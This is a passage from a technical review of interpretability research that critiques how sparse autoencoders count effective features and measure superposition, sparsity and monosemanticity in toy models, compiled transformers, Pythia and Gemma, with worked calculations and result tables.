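To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each represent 20 features with 5 neurons. The probability that a feature is zero ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. They computed a reference value of ψ for each model from its weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 of its activation vectors and computed ψ again from the latents. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94.

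They also tested the features-per-dimension score of Elhage and colleagues, which uses squared weights. On the toy models' own weights, it worked as well as the entropy score, and both had a correlation of 0.99. On the weights of the SAE dictionaries, it gave values from 0.1 to 0.7, while the reference values were between 1 and 4. The penalty on the latents changes the size of the dictionary's weights, so we can learn little about the network from their norms. A score based on weights would also count any latents that never fire.

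This is good evidence that an SAE can recover differences in superposition between toy models. It is weaker evidence for the boundary at ψ = 1, because doubling every value would leave the correlation unchanged. The toy models also exclude both counterexamples. All features in one model are equally likely to be zero, so no feature dominates because it is more common, and no feature is ever negative.

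### Dictionary size and penalty strength

A larger dictionary may split one feature into several latents, so F might keep growing as researchers add latents. Bereska and colleagues compare this to a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. To test whether F keeps growing, they used dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on a network with 64 hidden neurons that solves three parity problems. Each input contains four bits for each problem and three entries that select which problem to solve.

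With λ at 0.1 or 1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with λ at 0.01 it was still rising at the largest size. With λ at 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether. F therefore need not grow without limit, but this holds only when the penalty λ is in the right range, which depends on the network.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose all activations become c times as large. If the SAE's biases also grow by c, its latents and its reconstruction do too, so the squared error grows by c² and the penalty only by c. The loss becomes

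c² × [error + (λ/c) × sum of latents],

where both terms in the brackets have their original values. A penalty of λ on the enlarged activations therefore acts like λ/c on the original ones. If activations grow tenfold, a λ of 0.1 acts like 0.01, which is the setting at which the count kept rising. Rescaling a ReLU layer can enlarge its activations in this way without changing the network's output. Two SAEs with identical settings are thus comparable only if the activations have a similar scale, or if the researcher normalises them first.

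The penalty also changes the shares. Take a latent whose dictionary column w has length 1, and let r be the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

z = w·r − λ/2

if this is positive, and z = 0 otherwise. (The appendix by Bereska and colleagues has z proportional to w·r/λ, which would leave the shares unaffected by λ, but that does not follow from their loss.) Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger fraction. For two orthogonal columns with w·r equal to 1 and 0.1, F is 1.36 without a penalty, 1.22 with λ at 0.1, and 1 with λ at 0.2.

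In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues analyse such failures mathematically, calling them feature shrinking and feature vanishing. They conclude that standard SAEs generally do not recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

### Dropout and adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues consider comparisons valid when the SAEs have identical configurations, and two of their experiments meet this condition. The first varies dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. They trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the three parity problems, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9.

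Increasing dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, with the strongest effect in narrow networks, although earlier work found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network copies each feature to several neurons so that the feature survives random deactivation, which leaves less room for other features. The result fits the earlier distinction between polysemantic neurons and superposition. However, accuracy fell along with the feature count, so a simpler possible explanation is that some of the networks had fewer features because they had learned less of the task.

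The second experiment concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. If interference between features makes networks vulnerable to these examples, training on them should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, and each SAE had four times as many latents as its layer had neurons or channels.

The count rose to as much as twice its starting value when the network had to distinguish two classes, and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features and those with 512 gained them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features when they have spare capacity and drop them when they do not. Measuring the change in F is better than reporting an absolute count, because each network serves as its own baseline. It would still help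 to know whether adversarial training changed the scale of the activations.

### Reversing and sorting lists

The algorithmic networks come from *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that translates short, readable code into the weights of a transformer. It gives every variable its own set of dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others. This wastes dimensions, and Lindner and colleagues also showed how to compress the compiled model by training one matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions.

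Bereska and colleagues compiled two programs into networks, one that reverses a list and one that sorts it. The lists have at most five entries, each a number from 1 to 5. A compressed version of each network uses ReLU(WᵀWx) wherever the original would use a vector x from the residual stream, where W maps the original dimensions to N new ones. Training adjusts W so that the outputs and layer activations resemble the original's, and stops early if accuracy reaches 100%. They then trained SAEs with 100 latents on the final layer.

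The compiled reversal network has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, so its ψ is about 0.3. As compression reduced the width, ψ rose towards 1. Once the width matched the number of effective features, further compression reduced F along with N, and eventually the network stopped working. The sorting network followed the same pattern, with about 10 effective features. ψ never rose clearly above 1 in either task.

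Transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks also had 12 and 10 effective features. This agreement between compiled and trained networks is the paper's best evidence that F can reflect a property of the task. Bereska and colleagues suggest that absolute counts may be meaningful in such constrained settings, although they advise against them elsewhere. One could test this by matching the 12 latents to the program's variables, which the compiler labels. One could also train the same SAEs on random vectors with N dimensions. If F were still close to N, the match between F and N would be little evidence about the network.

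### Are algorithmic inputs too dense?

Bereska and colleagues think these networks avoid superposition because their features are not sparse. They argue that operations on lists need consistent activity on every input.

That description does not fit all of the variables. The compiler typically stores a variable with five possible values as five features, exactly one of which is active at a time. If the values are equally common, each feature is inactive 80% of the time and never interferes with the other four. Such features can share dimensions without any error, as another hand calculation shows. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the axes of a three-dimensional space, and give the five features the directions

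e₁, −e₁, e₂, −e₂ and e₃.

No two of these have a positive inner product, so the interference is zero or negative and the ReLU in ReLU(WᵀWx) removes it. The compressed network therefore recovers its five features exactly. An ideal SAE would find five equally active latents in three dimensions, so ψ would be 5/3. The architecture therefore allows a ψ above 1 for this kind of variable. The experiment shows that either training did not produce such a code for the whole network or the SAE did not detect it.

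Lindner and colleagues did find overlapping features in a compressed network. Their example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and compressing it from 14 dimensions to 6 hardly affected its performance. At 8 dimensions, the compression matrix had discarded the features for the three irrelevant letters and given mostly separate dimensions to the variables that the calculation needs. The features for positions in the list overlapped. They attribute this overlap to the position features being sparse and not occurring together, which is the opposite of the explanation for reversal and sorting, even though reversal also depends on positions. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because overlap between directions is a weaker condition than ψ above 1, and the tasks and compression methods differ.

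A network can also avoid superposition by encoding information differently. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network, it stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The original network uses a separate feature for each position to which a number might move, while the compressed one appears to store that position as the value of a single feature. If Bereska and colleagues' networks did something similar, they would need fewer features and less superposition.

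In the compressed-computation experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the training loss also determined whether features shared neurons, so sparsity is not the only condition for superposition. The compression of the compiled networks used squared error for the layer activations. This loss does not rule out superposition, since the standard toy models use it too.

If the features are dense, the result of Cui and colleagues also suggests that standard SAEs are unlikely to recover them. A low F might therefore reflect missing latents rather than an absence of superposition. The dense-input explanation is plausible for parts of these networks but untested. A direct test would be to compile the same program, vary how often each value appears in the lists, and check whether ψ changes.

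### Modular addition during grokking

Bereska and colleagues also tracked F while a network learned to add modulo 53. The network had 48 hidden neurons, was trained on 40% of the possible pairs, and showed grokking. They saved its weights every 250 steps over 25,000 steps. F fell sharply when the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly. The Gini coefficient in Nanda and colleagues' network changed at a similar stage of training.

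They compared F with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. In the simplest case,

V(ε) ≈ C × ε^ℓ

for small ε, where C is a constant. The exponent ℓ is the LLC.

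For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so ℓ is 1. For a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so ℓ is 1/4. This loss is zero along both axes, so many weight settings work equally well. With d weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, ℓ is d/2. Each halving of ε takes about ℓ more bits to specify the weights, so a lower LLC indicates a simpler network in the sense that its weights need less precision.

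No one can compute this volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by taking noisy training steps that stay near the current weights. They measure how much the loss rises on average, and a small rise means a low LLC.

In the modular-addition run, the LLC rose at first and then declined smoothly, whereas F dropped abruptly. The two had a correlation of 0.908. Bereska and colleagues take this as a sign that F also measures complexity, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A steadily falling line and a single step down at the halfway point have a correlation of 0.87 even if they are unrelated. The p-value below 0.001 adds little, because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. The experiment also used only one random seed.

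Both measures also have problems during training. The LLC is defined at a local minimum, which a network has generally not reached mid-run. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of volume, partly to study networks far from a minimum. F is again sensitive to the scale of the activations. Weight decay can shrink them during grokking, so the same λ acts as a stronger penalty and suppresses more latents, which could explain part of the drop in F. Repeating the measurement with normalised activations and several seeds would show how much.

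The network's algorithm could provide a more informative test than the LLC. A researcher could find the algorithm's frequencies with a Fourier transform and compare F with the number of directions needed to represent the waves at those frequencies. Judging by the circle example, the two numbers might differ widely, depending on how finely the SAE divides each wave.

### Pythia-70M

For the language model, Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues used SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits* on the model's activations from about 2 billion tokens of text. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and reads a vector of 512 numbers. Bereska and colleagues ran 20,000 text samples through the model and computed F for the output of every attention block and MLP, and for the residual stream after every layer.

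MLP outputs had the most effective features and attention outputs the fewest. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, then rose again before a final decline. Studies of intrinsic dimension, which estimate how many coordinates it takes to describe the activations, have also found a peak in the early to middle layers.

The paper gives two values for the peak. In the text, 21,000 latents are active at least sometimes in "MLP 1" and F is 5,600. A figure caption puts the count for the same MLP at 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. The text also mentions a factor of 20, which fits the caption but not the 5,600. With a width of 512, ψ is 10.9 for the lower value and 19.5 for the higher one. "MLP 1" sounds like the first MLP, but the appendix numbers the layers from 0 to 5, so it may be the second.

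The divisor is also debatable. These SAEs take the MLP's output as input, and in Pythia-70M each MLP has 2,048 neurons but only 512 output dimensions. Dividing by 2,048 gives 2.7 or 4.9. Neither divisor is wrong in itself, but 512 is the number of dimensions available to the SAE, not the number of neurons. Since these outputs can be negative, some latents may also be opposite halves of one signed feature, as in the second counterexample.

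Bereska and colleagues report that F levels off after 20,000 samples, which is also the total number of samples listed in their appendix. More text would make the plateau easier to judge, but it would not show how F depends on the dictionary, because they measured Pythia with only one dictionary size.

### Comparing the two kinds of network

The SAEs for the algorithmic networks and for Pythia differ too much to meet the paper's condition for comparing their ψ values. The measured ψ is at most about 1 in the algorithmic networks and between 11 and 20 in Pythia's busiest MLP. The table uses the compressed networks at the width where F equals N.

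| | Reversal | Sorting | Pythia, figure in the text | Pythia, figure in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, D | 100 | 100 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Width, N | 12 | 10 | 512 | 512 |
| Effective features, F | 12 | 10 | 5,600 | About 10,000 |
| ψ = F/N | 1 | 1 | 10.9 | About 20 |
| Highest possible ψ, D/N | 8.3 | 10 | 64 | 64 |
| F/D | 12% | 10% | 17% | About 31% |

F cannot exceed the number of latents, so at these widths neither algorithmic network could have reached even the lower Pythia figure, whatever its activations contained. If Bereska and colleagues had used 100 latents for Pythia, its ψ could not have exceeded 100/512, or 0.20, and it would have appeared less superposed than the five-number sorting network.

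The small dictionary did not force the low result for reversal and sorting, where ψ could have reached 8 or 10 but stayed near 1. However, the limit does make the size of the gap in ψ between the two kinds of network meaningless. Effective features as a share of the dictionary differ by a factor of about 1.4 to 3 between them, compared with 11 to 20 for ψ. This share does not measure superposition either, but it shows how much of the contrast is associated with the choice of D.

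Simpler counts have the same problem. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that the average number of active latents cannot be compared between dictionaries of different widths, and also reports this average as a percentage of dictionary width.

Comparing different SAEs for one language model would be enough to show that F depends on the SAE. The forum post *stefanhex s shortform* describes a public set for Pythia-70M with only about 4,000 and 16,000 latents. The smaller ones could not give an F of 5,600 or 10,000. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists others that differ from those of Marks and colleagues in their activation function and training data. Some of them allow only 16 latents to be active on each token and were trained on 8.2 billion tokens. Any of these choices could change F without changing the language model.

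Bereska and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They warn that an SAE can split one feature into several latents, merge several features into one, or learn latents that play no part in the network's computation. They add that F treats correlated latents as independent and misses features that a network spreads over several layers. Some of these errors raise the count and others lower it, but they need not cancel in a comparison. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has far more room to split features than one of 100, and the smaller dictionary is more likely to merge them. Both errors would widen the measured gap between Pythia and the algorithmic networks.

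A fair comparison would start by normalising the activations in both kinds of network and measuring them at the same point in the architecture. Researchers would then vary the number of latents and λ together until they found a range in which F stayed stable for each network, as Bereska and colleagues did for parity. Using the same ratio of latents to width would remove the difference in the upper limit on ψ, but the comparison could still be unfair, because eight latents per dimension may be more than enough to represent a list of five numbers and far too few for English text.

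## Whether dictionary features are sparse and have one meaning

Researchers count effective features by treating each latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as one feature of the network. Claims that language-model features are sparse are usually based on these latents too. Researchers support the counts and the claims by measuring how many latents are active, how well they reconstruct the activations, and how easily someone can describe them. But dictionaries with random parts, and dictionaries trained on random networks, also score well on several of these measures.

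### How many latents are active

The experimenter largely chooses an SAE's L0, the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, a stronger penalty lowers L0. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so its L0 is k. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so k is the average number kept per token. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and researchers tune the training towards a target L0.

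Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B with L0 set to 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. None of these is the number of features that the layer represents on a token. What the network does influence is how large an error remains at a given L0. The usual measure is the explained variance,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

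which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

A large dictionary can explain much of the variance without matching anything in the network. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, 160 random directions picked in advance explain on average 160/2,304, or 7%, of the squared length of a random vector. If the 160 are instead the vector's best matches from a dictionary of 73,728 random directions, their squared cosines with it add up to about 0.69. Because these directions overlap with one another, together they explain about 43% of the squared length. Korznikov and colleagues measured 43.0% for a BatchTopK SAE of this size whose directions were random and fixed. The close match is partly luck, since real activations do not point in random directions, but selection from a huge dictionary clearly accounts for much of the explained variance.

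Explained variance also gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance had no measurable function after the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it, while one trained to preserve the model's later computation used two.

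A sparse code may also miss part of the activations, and L0 describes only the part that the SAE reconstructs. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317) for D latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and approaches 19% as D grows, although that limit is an extrapolation.

### An early test of the sparsity assumption

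Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to test whether activations really are sparse sums of feature directions. They fitted dictionaries by minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients, and compared four scores:

1. the number of non-zero coefficients (L0);
2. the final value of the loss;
3. the average sum of the coefficients, divided by the average largest coefficient;
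4. the final loss divided by λ times the average largest coefficient.

For a single token, the third score is 1 divided by the largest share, which is the Hill number of infinite order. Coefficients of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 10/7, or 1.43, whereas L0 is 4. The fourth score is the third plus a penalty for any reconstruction error.

On synthetic data with a known number of active features, L0 was too high, while the last two scores were close to the true number up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also separated three sparse datasets from three that were not sparse sums of features. This separation may weaken under heavy superposition, the case researchers most want to detect, because the data start to look Gaussian when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

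Deng and colleagues then applied the fourth score to the token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models. The score was much lower than for Gaussian data in every model, and rose more slowly than the embedding size. They also measured the later layers of four small BERT models. Sparsity was highest in the embedding layer, fell in the middle layers, and rose again in the last layers.

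These results support the assumption better than an L0 value does, because they include a comparison with data that have no sparse features. But they do not show that the sparsity comes from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, passed word vectors through a two-layer network with random weights. SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with a sparser code than they needed for the original vectors, and this was also true when the inputs were Gaussian. A layer can therefore look sparser than Gaussian data without having learned anything.

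### Explanation scores on random transformers

Explanation scores for latents work much like those for neurons. A language model predicts a latent's activity from a written description. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 that do not, so random guessing scores 0.5. If a description covers 80% of the activating texts and the rest concern something unrelated, predictions that follow the description exactly score (40 + 50)/100, or 0.90, which is also the average they report for a fully trained SAE. A latent with two unrelated meanings can even score 1 if the description names both. A high score therefore shows that a latent's activity can be described well, which does not require the latent to have one meaning.

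Heap and colleagues asked whether such scores distinguish a trained language model from a random one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- the same model with all weights replaced by random values that have the original mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
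- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding.

They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the residual stream of each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent, then judged whether the words highlighted in each example were the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one.

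In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, while the control was near chance. The trained and random models' reconstruction scores were also closer to each other than to the control's. The gap in explanation scores was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note, however, that Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

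One explanation, suggested by the control, is that a random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can find latents that respond to single words and are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. The entropy was usually lower in the random models than in the trained ones, where it also rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained models that the explanation scores missed, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise.

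### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder, whose columns form the dictionary, at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active, at random values. In a third, called "soft-frozen", they trained the decoder but kept each column's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

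They tested the latents in two further ways. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a property such as the language of a text. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to see whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

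| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Fixed random decoder, matched to the spread of the activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 to the SAEs' 0.72 on probing and 0.73 to their 0.72 on causal editing. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The one that does best on probing is far behind on editing, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure. In the appendix's significance tests, which cover three model layers and two SAE types, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20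 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to its starting one, including a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough to be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a component of only 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Both are still far above what a worthless dictionary would score, so their main point holds in a weaker form.

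The choice of baseline matters even more for explanation scores. The soft-frozen dictionary averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. But explanation scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen dictionary's encoder was still trained. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Learning when latents are active therefore makes them easier to describe.

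Shi and colleagues add two qualifications. At the other two layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, causal-editing scores are all close to 0.5, so the comparison there gives little information. A dictionary with a fixed random decoder also did much worse than trained ones on a test by Makelov and colleagues, which measures whether a few latent edits can reproduce a known change in GPT-2 small's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs as such.

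### Two newer scores for monosemanticity

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a score that needs neither labels nor written explanations. They count a latent as active on an input if it exceeds its average training value, so each input has a set B of active latents. For two inputs, the Tversky index is

|B₁ ∩ B₂| / (|B₁ ∩ B₂| + α|B₁ \ B₂| + β|B₂ \ B₁|),

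where B₁ \ B₂ contains the latents active on the first input only. They set α and β to 1, which makes the index the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either input. A latent's score is the average index over pairs of inputs that activate it. The idea is that a latent for bird wings will appear together with latents for beaks and feathers, whereas the inputs of a polysemantic latent will have little else in common.

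They tested the score on SAEs for three image and image-text models, DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, but not on language models. The score agreed fairly well with an older one that compares images by their embeddings. The correlation across latents exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs for DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. CLIP's embeddings all point in similar directions, which inflates the older score.

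They also removed the latent that mattered most for recognising a class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. The table shows how strongly this drop correlated with each score across 18 SAEs per model.

| Model | Tversky score | Older embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The new score depends on L0, which limits its use for comparing SAEs. If two inputs have k active latents each and share only one, their index is 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.053 for k = 10 and 0.008 for k = 64. The SAEs in the experiment used k = 10, 32 or 64, and a small k also tends to concentrate a class in fewer latents. Part of the correlation with the accuracy drop could therefore come from k alone. The score also penalises latents for general concepts. A latent for the colour red has one meaning, but it can score low because a red car and a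 rose may share no other active latents.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose five criteria that a whole dictionary needs to meet if people are to use it for explanations. Their "atomic interpretable unit" framework requires that no two latents duplicate each other, the latents together cover all concepts, each latent has one concept, no latent is dead, and few latents are active on any input.

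An average over latents can hide failures of the third criterion, because some latents account for much more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its share of the total latent activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation, although the dictionaries had thousands of latents. Their monosemanticity score is called DAME.

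1. Rank the latents by dominance, divide them into four groups and sample from each.
2. Have a language model describe each sampled latent.
3. Choose three texts on which the latent has low, medium and high activation.
4. Ask a language model to put the three texts in order, using only the description.
5. Score the latent by the share of trials in which the whole order is correct.

Random guessing would succeed in one trial in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the success rate averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is real but modest. It appeared in 65% of the SAEs and varied with their design, from almost 6 points for BatchTopK to a small difference in the opposite direction for JumpReLU and another type. A wrong order also doesn't necessarily mean that a latent has several meanings, because a latent with one clear meaning may vary in strength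 for reasons that the description leaves out.

Duplication showed a similar pattern. Zhang and Wang linked two latents if their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7, and found that in the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many links as the average active latent. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active around "the" and another around possessives such as "their". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both on only 7. An annotator would give these latents separate meanings, but their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

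### Splitting, absorption and seeds

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The new latents may reflect real distinctions in the network, but the training objective can favour splitting even where no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data has two true features, each a round cluster in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found a two-valued position variable spread over at least ten latents, which were active on small, mostly separate groups of prompts.

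Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Let the perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ represent "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". A dictionary with one latent for each direction activates both latents on "short". In an alternative dictionary, the first latent is inactive on "short" and the second has the column w₁ + w₂. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the alternative activates one latent instead of two, so its sparsity penalty is lower. Its first latent means "begins with S, except *short*".

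Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". Removing a separate latent for "short" cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the scores the model converts to probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Average absorption rates rose with the width and sparsity of the dictionary and reached about 0.35 in their sweep. These rates depend on thresholds they set by hand.

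Dictionaries that are too narrow have the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one latent merges several correlated features.

These errors affect the counts differently. If a latent with share p of the total activation splits into s equal latents for separate contexts, the entropy rises by p ln s, so the number of effective features, F, grows by a factor of s^p. L0, the average number of active latents per token, stays the same because one of the s latents is active wherever the original was. For absorption, suppose the general feature is present on 20% of tokens and the specific one on half of those. Absorption then lowers L0 from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises F from 1.89 to 2.

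| Change in the dictionary | Latents in use | L0 | Effective features F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature split by context | More | Same | Higher |
| One feature absorbed by another | Same | Lower | Higher in the example |
| Correlated features merged | Fewer | Lower where they occur together | Usually lower |

A lower L0 can therefore come from absorption, with no change in how sparse the network's features are.

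Another difficulty is that retraining an SAE from a different random start can give the same counts with different latents. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In an experiment by Leask and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a counterpart in a second run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues cite a paper by Paulo and Belrose with the opposite conclusion in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), also described by Shi and colleagues, partly reconcile these findings. Latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to surface details, but together they occupied similar low-dimensional subspaces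 in every run. A researcher could therefore reliably count the dimensions of such a subspace, but not the features in it.

Even a stable latent may be made up of smaller units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of their variance using about four latents for each direction, which suggests that many of the original latents were combinations of smaller units.

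### Tests with known features

If the true features are known, researchers can check whether an SAE's directions match them. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They set up the SAEs to favour recovery, including by matching the number of latents (3,200) and the target L0 (20) to the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent.

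| SAE type | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 recovered | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The three SAE types that failed on equally common features still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. The problem is hard, with 32 features per dimension and one active feature for every five dimensions, but the TopK SAE solved the version with equally common features.

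Board games offer a more realistic test, because a researcher can list the facts about a position that a network needs. In a 2024 study summarised by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The study's coverage metric measures how well single latents classify each property of the board. Its board reconstruction metric tests whether latents that are at least 95% precise on training games can together rebuild the board in new games. The chess results were as follows.

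| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs, random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Here the random network differs clearly from the trained one, unlike in many of the Pythia experiments. Linear probes can recover nearly all of the board, so the SAEs missed much of the available information about it. The task also needs its own controls. In an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, reconstruction still reached 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered it to 0.01.

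Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on board reconstruction and coverage than dictionaries with 4,096, although the two sizes were indistinguishable on the usual scores, which do not use the board.

Even a perfect explanation score may not show that the network uses the feature described. If an SAE for a modular-addition network uses one latent per number, the description "active when the sum is 17" can predict a latent perfectly, even though the network computes with waves and has no separate feature for 17. Something similar may happen in language models. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found latents in Llama 3.1 8B that each cover a small stretch of a curved representation, such as the one for years. The dictionaries used far more latents than the representation has dimensions.

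So far, success with known features has been a poor guide to success on language models. TopK was by far the best type of sparse autoencoder on synthetic data, but on Gemma-2-2B, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions with random parts all performed similarly to their fully trained counterparts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on synthetic data came from the simplified setup. Chess also differs from text. Heap and colleagues point out that many words and topics are both rare and meaningful, so even a random network passes on sparse signals that people can describe, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

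Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin (2026) on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In that audit, the standard probing test gave accuracies above 0.99 to dictionaries whose average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If a score cannot distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones in this setting, a high value on a language model is weak evidence that the latents are the model's features.

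## The size of circuits and the sparsity of weights

Some researchers count the parts of a language model used for one behaviour, which avoids the question of what the model's features are. They choose a behaviour, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, and look for the smallest part of the network that still produces it. This part is called a circuit, and its size is the number of neurons, other units or connections in it. Weight sparsity is a separate but related measure. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum comment, explains that a network with few non-zero weights automatically has sparse interactions if its neurons and channels count as its features.

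### Pruning step by step

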